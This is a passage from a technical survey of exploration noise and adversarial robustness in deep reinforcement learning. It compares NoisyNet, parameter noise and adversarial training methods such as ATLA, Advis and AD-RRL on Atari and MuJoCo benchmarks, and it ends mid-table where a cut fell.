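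Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues independently developed a version that keeps the noise out of the learned network, in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017). At the start of each episode, the algorithm copies the policy, adds Gaussian noise to the copy's weights, and uses the copy to collect experience throughout the episode. Training then updates the original policy on this experience. The algorithm increases the noise when the two policies' actions are too similar and reduces it when they are too different.

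Holding the noise fixed gives the agent a consistent habit for a whole episode, such as a preference for turning right. Fortunato and colleagues also cite this consistency as an advantage of perturbing weights, but their DQN redraws the noise before every action, so it lacks this advantage.

### Exploration and learning speed in 2017

Fortunato and colleagues compared NoisyNet with epsilon-greedy on 57 Atari games, with three training runs of 200 million frames each. NoisyNet raised the median normalised score from 83 to 123 for DQN, from 132 to 172 for Dueling (a DQN variant that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action), and from 80 to 94 for A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm. Median scores with NoisyNet stayed above the baselines throughout training, so NoisyNet improved sample efficiency as well as final return.

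NoisyNet-DQN still scored below DQN in 11 of the 57 games, and in Hero it scored 6,246 against DQN's 15,176. It made practically no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where it averaged 3 points, compared with 2 for DQN and 4,753 for a human tester. The scores for individual games are the best that each run reached at any evaluation, which favours a method whose results fluctuate more.

A higher score doesn't prove that the agent explored better, either. Noise in the learning update changes the loss function, which might help the optimiser even if the agent visited the same states. Fortunato and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the two effects.

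Plappert and colleagues offer better evidence about exploration, because their noise affects only which experience the agent collects. They also adjusted it to change the agent's actions about as much as epsilon-greedy did. They trained agents on 21 Atari games for 40 million frames, again with three runs. Parameter noise often did better than epsilon-greedy, especially in Enduro and Freeway, and did about as well in the remaining games. Learning usually started much sooner with parameter noise, but the agent still failed at Montezuma's Revenge.

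Plappert and colleagues also used a chain of states that tests exploration almost in isolation. The agent starts in the second state and can move left or right. The first state gives a reward of 0.001 and the last gives 1. In a 75-state chain with 84 steps per episode, an agent that moves at random has far less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the far end. Epsilon-greedy failed once the chain was moderately long, whereas parameter noise solved much longer chains. But the best policy here is to go right in every state, which suits a method that makes the agent behave consistently throughout an episode. They warn that parameter noise would probably do less well if different states needed different actions.

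On simulated robots, the results depended on how often the task gave a reward. In two tasks with rare rewards, swinging up a pole and driving a car up a hill, DDPG found a successful policy only with parameter noise. In most standard locomotion tasks, it learned a good policy without any exploration noise. HalfCheetah was an exception. With other kinds of noise, or none, the agent got stuck wriggling along on its back, and parameter noise helped it escape. A defence could therefore suppress a lot of exploration in many MuJoCo tasks without lowering the return, so a good MuJoCo score is weak evidence that a defence leaves exploration intact.

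### NoisyNet agents under attack

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, proposed NoisyNet as a defence. They expected the noise to produce better policies and to make perturbations computed on one network less effective on another. They trained NoisyNet and epsilon-greedy versions of DQN on Enduro, Assault and Breakout without attacks, then attacked them using FGSM with b = 1/255. The white-box attacker knows the agent's network, while the black-box attacker computes perturbations on a replica trained by watching the agent play.

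NoisyNet lost less return than epsilon-greedy DQN in all three games under both kinds of attack, and its advantage was large under black-box attack. In a second experiment, the attacker targeted agents during training, once they had begun to converge. The attacker first trained a separate agent to pursue the attacker's goal. It then used a replica of the target to alter the target's observations so that the target would learn the same behaviour. NoisyNet again deteriorated less, and in Assault the attack hardly affected it.

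The evidence is limited. Behzadan and Munir trained only two agents for each method in each game, and they present the results as graphs without describing any error bars in the text. If the two methods were equally robust, NoisyNet would still come out ahead in all three games by chance one time in eight.

An earlier study by the same pair, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017), had suggested the opposite. They trained both versions of DQN on Breakout and Pong until both were close to their best return. As training continued, an attacker using FGSM with b = 0.004 perturbed each observation with probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.0. The attack was white-box and aimed to cause any wrong action rather than a particular one.

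At 0.2 and 0.4, the return fell steadily and then recovered as the agents adapted. At 0.8 and 1.0, neither version recovered before the experiment ended. NoisyNet fell further than epsilon-greedy but began to recover after fewer training iterations. Behzadan and Munir interpret the larger fall as lower robustness and the earlier recovery as greater resilience.

In tests without an attack, agents trained at 0.2 or 0.4 performed almost as well as the original ones, whereas agents trained at 0.8 or 1.0 did far worse. When the attacker perturbed every observation, agents trained under attack did better than agents trained normally, and epsilon-greedy did better than NoisyNet.

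Moderate attacks during training did little lasting damage to clean return, but they used up training steps because the agent spent the dip in performance relearning what it could already do. The attacks began only when learning was nearly complete, so the experiment can't show how much an attack from the first step would slow learning or narrow exploration.

### The recovery threshold

Replay memory partly explains the dip. When the attack begins, the memory is full of clean experience. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the agent can't start to adapt until the memory holds enough perturbed observations for random training batches to represent them properly. This explains a delay but not the failure to recover at higher attack probabilities.

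Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, saw the same division in CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, and proposed that the threshold is one half. But both studies tested the same four probabilities, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. The division could also depend on the length of the experiments, since an agent that hasn't recovered by the end might do so later.

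The threshold probably also depends on the size of the perturbation. *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (2021) reports experiments on four games with DQN and QR-DQN, a variant that predicts the spread of possible returns. Both were trained on adversarially perturbed observations, and the return at which each levelled off depended on the perturbation budget b. An agent that can still learn under a given attack probability at b = 0.004 may therefore fail to learn under the same probability at b = 0.04.

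Behzadan and Munir trained and tested their 2017 agents with the same one-step attack, FGSM, so the agents may have learned to withstand it without becoming much harder to fool in general. Zhang and colleagues later attacked DQN agents on four Atari games with ten-step PGD, at nearly the same budget of 1/255, and found that plain adversarial training was mostly ineffective.

### Why the two studies disagree

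The two studies are close enough in design that the conflict needs an explanation.

| | Study of 2017 | Study of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Breakout, Pong | Enduro, Assault, Breakout |
| Budget b | 0.004 | 1/255, about 0.0039 |
| Agents in the test-time comparison | trained under attack | trained without attack |
| Attack during training | white-box, any wrong action | black-box, a chosen policy |
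| Smaller loss from attack during training | epsilon-greedy | NoisyNet |
| Better under attack at test time | epsilon-greedy | NoisyNet |
| Training runs per method and game | not stated | two |

The budgets differ by only 2%, so they can't explain the difference in results. A more promising explanation for the test-time results is that the 2017 agents had already trained under attack. Behzadan and Munir suggest, without testing it, that epsilon-greedy agents learned a more robust policy because they took longer to begin recovering and so met a wider variety of perturbed observations. If that is right, the two results are compatible, because NoisyNet could be more robust after ordinary training and still benefit less from training under attack.

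This explanation has two weaknesses. First, the 2017 paper states that epsilon-greedy did better "in all cases", which may include the normally trained agents used as a reference. If so, the two studies directly contradict each other on Breakout. Second, the explanation doesn't cover the attacks during training, for which the studies reached opposite results even though both attacked agents near convergence.

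The difference in measurement does little to explain the studies' disagreement either. The 2018 study compares how much return each agent lost, while the 2017 study compares how much return remained. An agent that drops from 300 to 200 loses less than one that drops from 400 to 250, but still ends up with the lower score. For this to explain the disagreement, NoisyNet would have to start from a lower clean return than DQN, but Fortunato and colleagues reported 516 for NoisyNet-DQN and 396 for DQN in Breakout.

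The attacker's knowledge seems to better explain the results of the attacks during training. In the 2018 experiments, the attacker worked from a replica, which matches the target less well when the target's weights keep changing. The attacker in the 2017 experiments didn't have this problem because it had the target's current weights. If this explanation is right, parameter noise makes the network harder to approximate without access to its weights, but doesn't make its decisions any more stable.

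The white-box result of 2018, in which NoisyNet did better even though the attacker knew the network, still needs explaining. It depends heavily on what the attacker knew. A NoisyNet agent learns values of μ and σ but acts with a particular draw of z. An attacker who knows μ and σ but not the draw computes the gradient for a slightly different network from the one the agent is using.

The two-action layer gives a rough idea of how much keeping the draw secret might matter. In this example, the attacker can shift each of the layer's two inputs by up to b. With the mean weights, lowering the first input and raising the second both favour right over left, but for about 24% of draws, raising the second input favours left. On average, an attacker who knows only the means closes the gap by 0.50b, and one who sees the draw closes it by 0.54b. Secrecy therefore weakens the attack by only about 7%,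 even though the noise changes the agent's action in a quarter of draws. The protection would be greater if the noise were larger relative to the means. If the noise in each input's effect were twice the size of the mean effect, secrecy would weaken the attack by about 44%.

Researchers usually test randomised defences with attacks that average the gradient over many draws of the noise, but neither Behzadan and Munir paper describes such an attack. The 2018 paper also doesn't specify which draw the white-box attacker used. NoisyNet's advantage in that paper may come from a poorly aimed attack, more stable decisions or chance, and we can't tell which from the published results. The 2018 paper cites the 2017 one but doesn't discuss the disagreement between them.

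In a later comparison, *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) tested nine training methods, including NoisyNet, on Pong, Freeway and two simpler tasks. As well as attacking the agents, they calculated how large a perturbation each agent's decision provably withstands. RadialRL, which uses robust regularisation, did best on Freeway. The calculation applies to an agent that averages its Q-values over many noised copies of each observation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of parameter noise.

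More exploration can make an agent easier to harm. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021), the adversary falsified the rewards instead of the observations. Agents with the highest exploration rates failed to reach the goal even when attacks were rare. Epsilon-greedy exploration held up better than softmax exploration, which favours actions with higher estimated values. Exploration rates that changed during training held up better than fixed ones. Above an attack probability of 40%, every policy collapsed within a few steps. The similarity to the threshold for observation attacks may be a coincidence, since false rewards change what the agent is trained to achieve.

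### Robust exploration by Langevin Monte Carlo

*Robust Exploration with Adversary via Langevin Monte Carlo* (Hsu and Pajic, 2024) presents REAL, a method that uses noise to explore and an adversary to make the agent robust. Hsu and Pajic don't expect exploration noise to provide robustness by itself.

The noise enters through the learning rule. Ordinary training moves each weight a small step down the gradient of the loss. Langevin Monte Carlo adds a random push to every step:

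new weight = old weight − η · gradient + √(2η/β) · z

Here η is the step size, z is a standard Gaussian random number, and a larger β means less noise. The weights keep moving among values that fit the data reasonably well and never settle at a single best value. The range of these values shrinks as the amount of data grows.

For example, let one weight estimate the reward of one action, and let the loss be the sum of squared errors over the n rewards seen so far. With β = 0.5 and very small steps, the weight varies around the average reward with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 1 after one try and 0.1 after a hundred. The estimate for a rarely tried action will sometimes be the highest, so the agent tries that action, while the estimate for a familiar action hardly changes. Here the amount of data sets the effective noise, whereas NoisyNet learns its noise scales by gradient descent.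 Hsu and Pajic use a version with adaptive step sizes and small batches of replayed experience, which only approximates this behaviour.

With a fixed probability p, the adversary replaces the agent's action with its own, as in the first of Tessler and colleagues' two formulations. The adversary has its own Q-function, receives the negative of the agent's reward and explores with the same Langevin noise as the agent. Training alternates between updating the adversary for a number of episodes and updating the agent. This training protects the agent against disturbed actions but not against altered observations.

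Hsu and Pajic tested the method on chains of 25, 50 and 75 states, with the same rewards as in Plappert and colleagues' chain and a best possible return of 10. They compared five versions of DQN, including NoisyNet, over ten runs each. The Langevin version generally scored highest, with or without an adversary at p = 0.01. All five scored lower under attack, and training with the adversary recovered some of the loss. Bootstrapped DQN, which keeps several Q-functions and follows one of them for a whole episode, did well on the 25-state chain without an adversary but poorly with one, even when it had trained with the adversary. Hsu and Pajic report average returns without error bars, saying the standard errors were similar, so readers can't judge whether the smaller differences are reliable.

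NoisyNet did so poorly on the chains that Hsu and Pajic left it out of their next experiment. Plappert and colleagues had success with parameter noise, and the difference may come from how often the noise is redrawn. Early in training, the values of left and right are nearly equal, so redrawing the noise before every action makes the agent choose a direction more or less at random at each step, while keeping one draw for a whole episode can move it a long way in one direction.

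The chain tests exploration well, but it is a poor test of the trade-off between robustness and clean return, because going right everywhere is the best policy with or without the adversary. The attack is also mild. In an 84-step episode on the longest chain, the adversary acts 0.84 times on average, and each forced move left delays an agent that always goes right by about two steps. The agent's expected loss of return is therefore at most about 1.7 out of 10. A much larger drop would mean that the agent hadn't reliably learned to go right.

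The second task was a computer simulation of deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease in which an implanted electrode sends pulses into the brain. The agent chose among 12 pulse frequencies, from 15 to 180 Hz. Its reward penalised high frequencies, which can cause side effects, and a pattern of brain activity associated with the disease. Hsu and Pajic judged the result by an error index, the share of simulated neurons in the thalamus that respond wrongly, and aimed to keep it below 0.1.

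Hsu and Pajic tested three methods with an adversary choosing the frequency 10% of the time, and the index rose for all three. REAL kept it around 0.1, better than ordinary DQN and Bootstrapped DQN. They continued training each adversary after the agent had finished learning, which makes the test harder than one against the adversary the agent trained with.

They do not report how an agent trained with the adversary performs without it in either task, so their results don't show whether REAL's robustness lowers clean return. The final scores also don't show how many extra training steps the adversary adds. The method alternates between training two Q-functions, and the adversary's turns also use environment steps.

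## Experiments that put an adversary into training

An adversary that acts during training changes the data the agent learns from. A DQN agent stores both clean and perturbed experience in its replay memory. Behzadan and Hsu tried to work out how much perturbed experience such an agent can tolerate, and proposed a threshold of one half.

### How perturbed experience biases learning

DQN learns from the temporal-difference error, the gap between its target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), and its current estimate. When an adversary alters an observation, the replay memory stores the altered version, but the reward and next state still follow from the true state. If the altered observation looks like another state s, the agent will learn the value of s partly from rewards and next states that came from the true state.

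Suppose genuine experiences of s have a target of 10, and experiences that only look like s have a target of 4. If a share p of the experiences is perturbed, the average target is 10 − 6p, which is 8.8 at p = 0.2 and 5.2 at p = 0.8.

Behzadan and Hsu write the expected error as a weighted sum of this sort. For the bias to shrink, they require the probability of drawing a clean experience of s to rise from one training iteration to the next. They then assume uniform sampling and an adversary that is content with any wrong action, and reduce the requirement to

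probability of drawing a clean experience that starts in s > p(attack), for every state s

which they interpret as p(attack) < 0.5.

This derivation is informal in several places. The first requirement concerns a change over time and the second compares two levels, and Behzadan and Hsu don't explain how one leads to the other. With a constant attack rate, the first requirement is never met. When attacks begin at a rate of 0.2, the clean share of the memory falls from 100% to 80% and stays there, yet agents attacked at that rate recover. Taken literally, the second requirement is hardly ever met either. In a memory with 1,000 equally common states, the probability of drawing any one of them is 0.001, so the attack rate would have to be below 0.001. To get one half, we have to consider the experiences of a single state and require the clean ones to outnumber the perturbed ones, so that 1 −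 p > p.

But an algorithm that minimises squared error learns the average target, which changes smoothly with p, so a majority has no special importance. The bias does harm when it changes which action looks best. If the agent's other action is worth 8, the agent switches to it once 10 − 6p falls below 8, at p = 1/3. If the other action is worth 5, the agent doesn't switch until p = 5/6. So the threshold should vary with the task's rewards, and there is no reason to expect it to be one half in general.

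The analysis also treats a perturbed observation as if it were another genuine state. At small budgets, a perturbed Atari screen rarely matches another genuine screen, so clean and perturbed experience mix only to the extent that the network treats similar inputs alike. The analysis measures "bias" relative to a state's clean value, but an agent that will face the same attack at test time needs to estimate the state's value under attack.

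In the CartPole experiment, the return peaked early at attack probabilities of 0.8 and 1.0, but the peak vanished about 50,000 steps after the attack began. The replay memory held 50,000 experiences, so the last clean one was overwritten at about that time. This is decent evidence that the contents of the memory matter, but not that the threshold is one half.

### Exploring the mistakes an attacker would cause

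Behzadan and Hsu also object to what they call "blanket perturbation", in which every state has the same chance of being perturbed. A wrong move in Pong does little harm while the ball is travelling away but may lose a point when it arrives. If an adversary perturbs both moments equally often, many training steps go to mistakes that don't matter.

Their alternative, adversarially guided exploration, changes how the agent picks exploratory actions. The probability of action a in state s is

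exp[(max Q − Q(s, a)) / τ] / sum of the same expression over all actions

where max Q is the highest Q-value in that state and τ is a temperature. With Q-values of 10 and 8 and τ = 1, the two terms are e⁰ = 1 and e² ≈ 7.39, so the probabilities are about 0.12 and 0.88. The rule favours the worse action. Boltzmann exploration, the standard method on which it is based, has the opposite sign and would give the better action 0.88. If the Q-values are 10 and 9.9, the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.52. The agent therefore explores almost evenly where mistakes are cheap and mostly makes the mistake where it is expensive.

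For τ, Behzadan and Hsu use the decaying epsilon of epsilon-greedy, and they say this keeps the agent greedy in the limit. But the formula on its own favors the worse action more strongly as τ falls. At τ = 0.1, the agent in the example would choose the worse action all but two times in a billion. The scheme makes sense only if the agent uses the formula just for epsilon-greedy's exploration steps. Their settings list a final exploration probability of 0.02, or one step in fifty.

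Used that way, the rule resembles Tessler and colleagues' fixed-probability formulation, with the agent's own Q-function as the adversary. It lets the agent experience the consequences of being fooled without computing a perturbation. It might also help ordinary exploration, because the agent often tries actions it rates as bad, including any it has badly underestimated. But it also wastes steps on actions the agent already knows to be bad. And because the rule alters actions rather than observations, the agent can learn from it what to do after a wrong move, but can't learn from it alone how to interpret a perturbed observation correctly.

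The evidence comes from CartPole alone, a task with four inputs and two actions. Training with the new rule converged and was more stable than with epsilon-greedy. Behzadan and Hsu then trained a second DQN agent to attack each finished policy. This attacker did less damage to the policy trained with the new rule, needed more perturbations, and had not converged after 100,000 iterations, whereas it converged at around 90,000 against the epsilon-greedy policy. This is encouraging, but the measure of robustness is provisional because the attacker was still learning.

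The claim about sample efficiency is weaker. Behzadan and Hsu compare the training curve of an agent that uses their rule with the recovery of a trained DQN agent after an attack begins. Those are different tasks, so comparing the number of steps each took gives only weak evidence about how robustness affects sample efficiency. The abstract and conclusion also refer to a comparison with parameter noise, but the results compare their rule only with epsilon-greedy. Parameter noise appears only as a setting in the lists of training parameters.

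### Counting the adversary's steps

The number of training samples an adversary adds depends on whether it has to learn. Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent on random noise and on FGSM perturbations, and Behzadan and Munir's Breakout and Pong agents adapted to FGSM the same way. FGSM needs only the gradient of the agent's own network, so it uses no environment steps. The extra samples are the ones the agent uses to relearn.

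A learned adversary takes more resources to train against. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained an adversary that applies forces to the agent's simulated body. The agent and the adversary take turns learning while the other stays fixed, and the adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward. Tessler and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of setup with an adversary that disturbs the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues (2021) extended it to observations with ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), in which the adversary sees the true state and outputs a perturbed one within the budget b.

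If the agent and the adversary train in alternating turns of equal length, the environment has run for 2N steps by the time the agent has trained for N. An agent described as having trained for 2 million steps has then used 4 million. A learning curve that counts only the agent's steps therefore makes the method look twice as fast as it is. If the adversary gets one turn for every ten of the agent's, the total is only 1.1N. Judging sample efficiency thus requires the ratio of turns as well as the reported number of agent steps, and a fair baseline is an agent trained without an adversary for the same total number of steps.

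The adversary has to learn against the current agent. Once the agent has changed, old episodes no longer show how it responds to perturbations, so it is hard to save samples by reusing them. In *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) identify this as the reason ATLA and its successors stayed with on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which already need more samples than SAC.

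The adversary's task can also be harder than the agent's. In Hopper, ATLA's adversary must choose 11 numbers at each step, one for each input, whereas the agent chooses 3 torques. A variant called PA-ATLA simplifies the task by having the adversary pick a target action for the agent. An FGSM calculation then finds the perturbation that pushes the agent towards that action.

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) re-implemented both methods and timed them on HalfCheetah. ATLA took 2.1 times as long as plain PPO, and PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long. The SA regulariser, which has no learned adversary, took 1.9 times as long, so ATLA is hardly slower than the regulariser in a fast simulator. But ATLA spent twice as long as the regulariser collecting and processing experience. Andam and colleagues trained every method for 2 million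 steps, and they class ATLA among the methods that need additional samples, so the 2 million probably counts only the steps used to train the agent. ATLA's longer collection and processing time also suggests this, although running a second network at each step takes time too.

### Estimating the attack from ordinary experience

Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis (adversarial importance sampling), avoids the second set of steps by reusing the agent's ordinary episodes. Importance sampling uses episodes from one policy to estimate how another would perform. It gives more weight to actions that the second policy would take more often than the first.

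Suppose an agent in a one-step task takes a good action worth 10 with probability 0.9 and a bad action worth −10 with probability 0.1. The worst perturbation within the budget would change these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. In 100 clean episodes, the agent takes the good action about 90 times and the bad one about 10 times. Each good episode gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, and each bad one gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. The weighted average return is (90 × 0.67 × 10 − 10 × 4 × 10)/100 = 2, which equals the agent's expected return under attack, even though no adversary acted in any of the episodes.

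The method can only reweight actions the agent has tried. If the agent takes the bad action once in a thousand episodes, a batch of 100 will usually contain no example of it, and the estimate is 6 instead of 2. When a batch does contain one, that episode has a weight of 400 and lowers the estimate to −34. The estimate of an agent's robustness is therefore poorer when the agent explores less. The weights also multiply over the steps of an episode, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives the episode a weight of almost 14,000.

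Andam and colleagues reduce this problem by raising the budget gradually, estimating returns over short stretches of an episode, and using estimators with a little more bias but less variance. To find the worst-case probabilities, they compute bounds on the network's output over all perturbations within the budget. They apply the bounds to each action separately, so the probabilities need not sum to 1 and the estimate is approximate. The training loss then either rewards a high estimated return under attack or penalises the gap between that estimate and the clean return.

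The comparison below is based on 2,328 attacker training runs against each agent. Robust return is the agent's result against the strongest of those attackers.

| Method | HalfCheetah, b = 0.15: clean / robust | Hopper, b = 0.075: clean / robust | Walker2d, b = 0.05: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA regulariser | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
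| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis has the highest robust return in all three tasks. The table has no row for plain PPO, so the defences can be compared with one another but not with an undefended agent. Compared with the SA regulariser, Advis has a clean return 955 points lower and a robust return 441 points higher on Hopper. On Walker2d its clean return is 1,502 lower and its robust return 1,754 higher, and on HalfCheetah the differences are only 122 and 316. The method that saves samples thus seems to reduce clean return, at least on two of the three tasks. Part of this may come from how Andam and colleagues chose the settings. They first discarded agents with poor clean returns and then took the most robust of the rest, which favours robustness wherever the two conflict. With three training runs per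 method and standard deviations above 1,000 in much of the Walker2d column, the exact sizes of these trade-offs are not very reliable.

ATLA's result is more surprising, because the agent trains against a learned adversary and its score on HalfCheetah still falls from 5,401 to 343. The agent may have learned to withstand only the particular adversaries it faced in training. The strongest attacker settings mostly differed between defences, so an attacker trained from scratch can find weaknesses that the training adversary missed. Andam and colleagues also tested each method by itself, whereas earlier work often added the SA regulariser to ATLA, so some of ATLA's published robustness may have come from the regulariser.

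They left out another method, ACoE, because it had not converged after 2 million steps. This is reasonable when comparing robustness, but one would want to see such cases when comparing sample efficiency.

### Adversaries that start weak

A full-strength adversary can prevent an agent early in training from learning anything, so several groups have tried strengthening the adversary gradually. In their version of ATLA, Andam and colleagues raise the adversary's budget step by step during the agent's turns, while the adversary always trains with the full budget. They consider this schedule, which the original implementation lacked, important for convergence.

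Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) use a curriculum of increasingly strong attacks. They train several agents at each level, start the next level from the best of them, and skip levels when they can. Skipping levels saves samples, but the parallel runs also count toward the total, so training three agents at a level takes three times as many steps as training one. Reddi and colleagues (2024) instead weaken the adversary by having it act nearly at random at first and become more rational as training goes on.

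Nakanishi and colleagues start with a weak adversary to avoid pessimistic exploration early in training. At that stage the agent's Q-values are mostly guesses, and a worst-case calculation picks out the lowest of them. An agent that acts on these values may avoid anything risky before it has learned what is actually dangerous. In Hopper, it might just stand still. They report that strengthening the adversary gradually gave stable scores and better robustness in Hopper and Ant (a four-legged body). They didn't measure which states the agent visited, so avoiding poor exploration is a plausible but untested explanation for these results.

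### An adversary without its own episodes

Nakanishi and colleagues built their method on SAC, and the agent collects its experience without perturbations. When the algorithm draws an experience from the replay memory, it estimates how badly the current policy would do if the observation were perturbed, and it uses that estimate to update both the Q-function and the policy. The Q-function still receives the true state, so it can estimate the value of an action chosen from a perturbed observation. In one respect the method is closer to robust regularisation than to adversarial training, since the attack exists only in the learning update.

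They propose two versions. The first draws 64 noisy copies of an observation and gives more weight to copies on which the policy chooses badly. If v is the value of the action chosen on each copy, the value that enters the learning target is

−τ · log[ average of exp(−v/τ) ]

For two copies with values 10 and 2, this gives 4.3 at τ = 4. It gives 6.0, the ordinary average, at τ = 2,048, and approaches 2, the worst case, as τ approaches zero. Changing τ alone therefore shifts training between random noise and an attacker.

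The second version mixes uniform noise with the worst perturbation found in five steps of PGD, and the share of worst-case perturbations rises during training from zero to 80% or 100%. It uses the usual kind of budget, which makes its results easier to compare with other work. The agents trained for 1 million steps on Hopper, 2 million on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and 3 million on Ant, and the adversary used none of these steps. The figures are medians over 16 training runs, and robust return is the lowest median across the attacks tested.

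| Task | Plain SAC: clean / robust | With the adversary: clean / robust | Change in clean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13,111 / −1,140 | 7,682 / 4,279 | −41% |
| Hopper | 3,278 / 1,840 | 3,310 / 3,149 | +1% |
| Walker2d | 5,588 / 2,253 | 5,929 / 5,135 | +6% |
| Ant | 5,379 / −542 | 5,957 / 2,052 | +11% |

This comparison is better evidence than most because both sides use the same base algorithm and number of steps, and there are many runs. Robustness greatly reduced clean return in one task and did not reduce it in the other three.

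Varying the strength of the defence gave a similar pattern. On HalfCheetah, weaker settings raised clean return but lowered robustness. On Hopper and Walker2d, weaker settings lowered robustness without raising clean return. On Ant, a moderate defence did best even without an attack, and a very strong one lowered clean return.

Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that robustness in HalfCheetah requires conservative behaviour. The reward functions may explain why. Hopper and Walker2d give a bonus for staying upright, so a cautious gait earns some reward even without an attack. HalfCheetah has no such bonus, and a plain SAC agent that reaches 13,111 is probably running in a way that leaves little room for error. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation directly.

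These methods save samples but need more computation. Each update requires either 64 evaluations of noisy copies or repeated gradient steps, and Nakanishi and colleagues list reducing this computation as future work. They also adapted WocaR, a method with a separate worst-case value network, to SAC. Its adversary uses no environment steps, but performance on these four tasks still collapsed as the budget grew, because the worst-case values fell too low.

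### Adversarial episodes from a learned model

In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) have the adversary act on a model of the environment instead of the environment itself. Their method, AD-RRL, is meant for changed dynamics, such as a heavier body or a slippery floor, and they didn't test it against attacks on observations.

AD-RRL collects real experience with the current policy. It then trains a diffusion model to generate ten-step stretches of experience. A diffusion model is a network that turns random numbers into realistic data by removing noise in many small steps. A second network predicts the return of each stretch, and at every denoising step the algorithm nudges the states towards a lower predicted return. The policy then trains on these unfavourable but plausible stretches, and the cycle repeats.

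The underlying objective is the conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction of episodes. If nine out of ten equally likely episodes return 100 and the tenth returns 20, the ordinary average is 92 and the average over the worst tenth is 20. Maximising the average over the worst tenth is equivalent to playing against an adversary that can make any episode up to ten times as likely.

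AD-RRL extends PolyGRAD, which uses the same kind of model without steering it towards bad outcomes, so PolyGRAD is the right baseline for measuring the adversary's effect. Both methods trained for 1.5 million real steps. The table gives clean returns with standard errors over five runs.

| Task | PolyGRAD | AD-RRL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,280 ± 14 | 2,999 ± 432 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,879 ± 626 | 4,126 ± 247 | 2,408 ± 546 |
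| Walker2d | 3,489 ± 457 | 4,358 ± 187 | 1,894 ± 349 |
| Reacher (moving an arm to a target) | −4.48 ± 0.13 | −3.97 ± 0.13 | −5.17 ± 0.57 |

Foffano and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't trade clean return for robustness, and the figures are consistent with that. The figures are weaker evidence of a gain over PolyGRAD, because the difference clearly exceeds the noise only on Reacher. On Walker2d it is a little under two standard errors.

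When Foffano and colleagues changed friction, mass or gravity at test time, AD-RRL usually matched or outperformed the other methods, but its performance declined under some extreme changes. They suspect that the model rarely generates episodes so unlike those it was trained on, which is the same obstacle that Lu and colleagues describe in their proof.

The model-free methods, which learn without a model of the environment, trained for 3 million steps, while AD-RRL trained for 1.5 million and still matched or exceeded them on average. A method that needs 2N samples should have to pass this kind of comparison. But the result doesn't show that the adversary saves samples. PolyGRAD also uses 1.5 million steps and beats PPO in every task in the table, so the saving comes mainly from the model of the environment.

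Generating synthetic steps also takes computing time. AD-RRL needed 3 days and 20 hours on a computing node with an A100 graphics processor, PolyGRAD needed 2 days and 14 hours, and PPO took about half an hour on a laptop. The hardware differs too much for an exact ratio between AD-RRL and PPO, but the adversary added about 50% to PolyGRAD's training time. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a physical robot, where each step takes real time and causes wear, but it is not worthwhile for a simulator that produces millions of steps in minutes.

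### When an adversary raises clean return

Other papers report results similar to Nakanishi and colleagues' on Ant. Pinto and colleagues reported that RARL did better than its baseline even with no adversary at test time, and Tessler and colleagues also reported improvements without disturbances. Tessler and colleagues attribute their improvements to implicit regularisation, meaning that training for robustness to disturbed actions discourages the network from relying on fragile details of its training experience. An adversary might also raise clean return by forcing the agent into difficult situations, so that it explores more and learns to recover.

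The Ant experiments help to separate these explanations. Nakanishi and colleagues collected all their experience without perturbations, so the attack couldn't push the agent into new states directly and could affect exploration only by changing the policy. They also trained SAC with the SA regulariser, which includes no adversary that plans ahead, and this too raised the clean return on Ant, to 5,692. In a second set of experiments, with the defences configured for larger Gaussian noise, the return was 6,947 with the SA regulariser, 6,817 with the 64-copy adversary and 5,379 with plain SAC. The successful methods all make decisions less sensitive to small changes in the input, which favours the regularisation explanation, at least for Ant.

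Nakanishi and colleagues similarly suggest that a moderate amount of pessimism or regularisation stabilises learning on Ant, which has many more inputs than the other three bodies. Their learning curves on Ant were steadier with a defence than without one. If they are right, part of the gain comes from plain SAC being unreliable on this task, and a better-tuned baseline might shrink it. They also tried seven strengths of the SA regulariser, which gave that defence more chances to find a good setting than the undefended agent had, although taking the median of 16 runs limits the effect of luck.

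Experiments with RARL and other methods that use a learned adversary also need to rule out the effect of extra training. If the two players together used 2N steps and the baseline used only N, the baseline might have caught up with 2N steps.

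## Ablations that change where the noise enters

ATLA's adversary acts while the agent collects experience, whereas the SAC-based adversary that Nakanishi and colleagues proposed in 2024 is used only in the learning update. Comparing the two doesn't show which location matters, because they also use different learning algorithms. An ablation that moves the noise within one algorithm and changes nothing else can test whether the noise hurts by corrupting the data or the update.

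### Four combinations

| Data collection | Learning update | Example | What a comparison with the plain agent measures |
|---|---|---|---|
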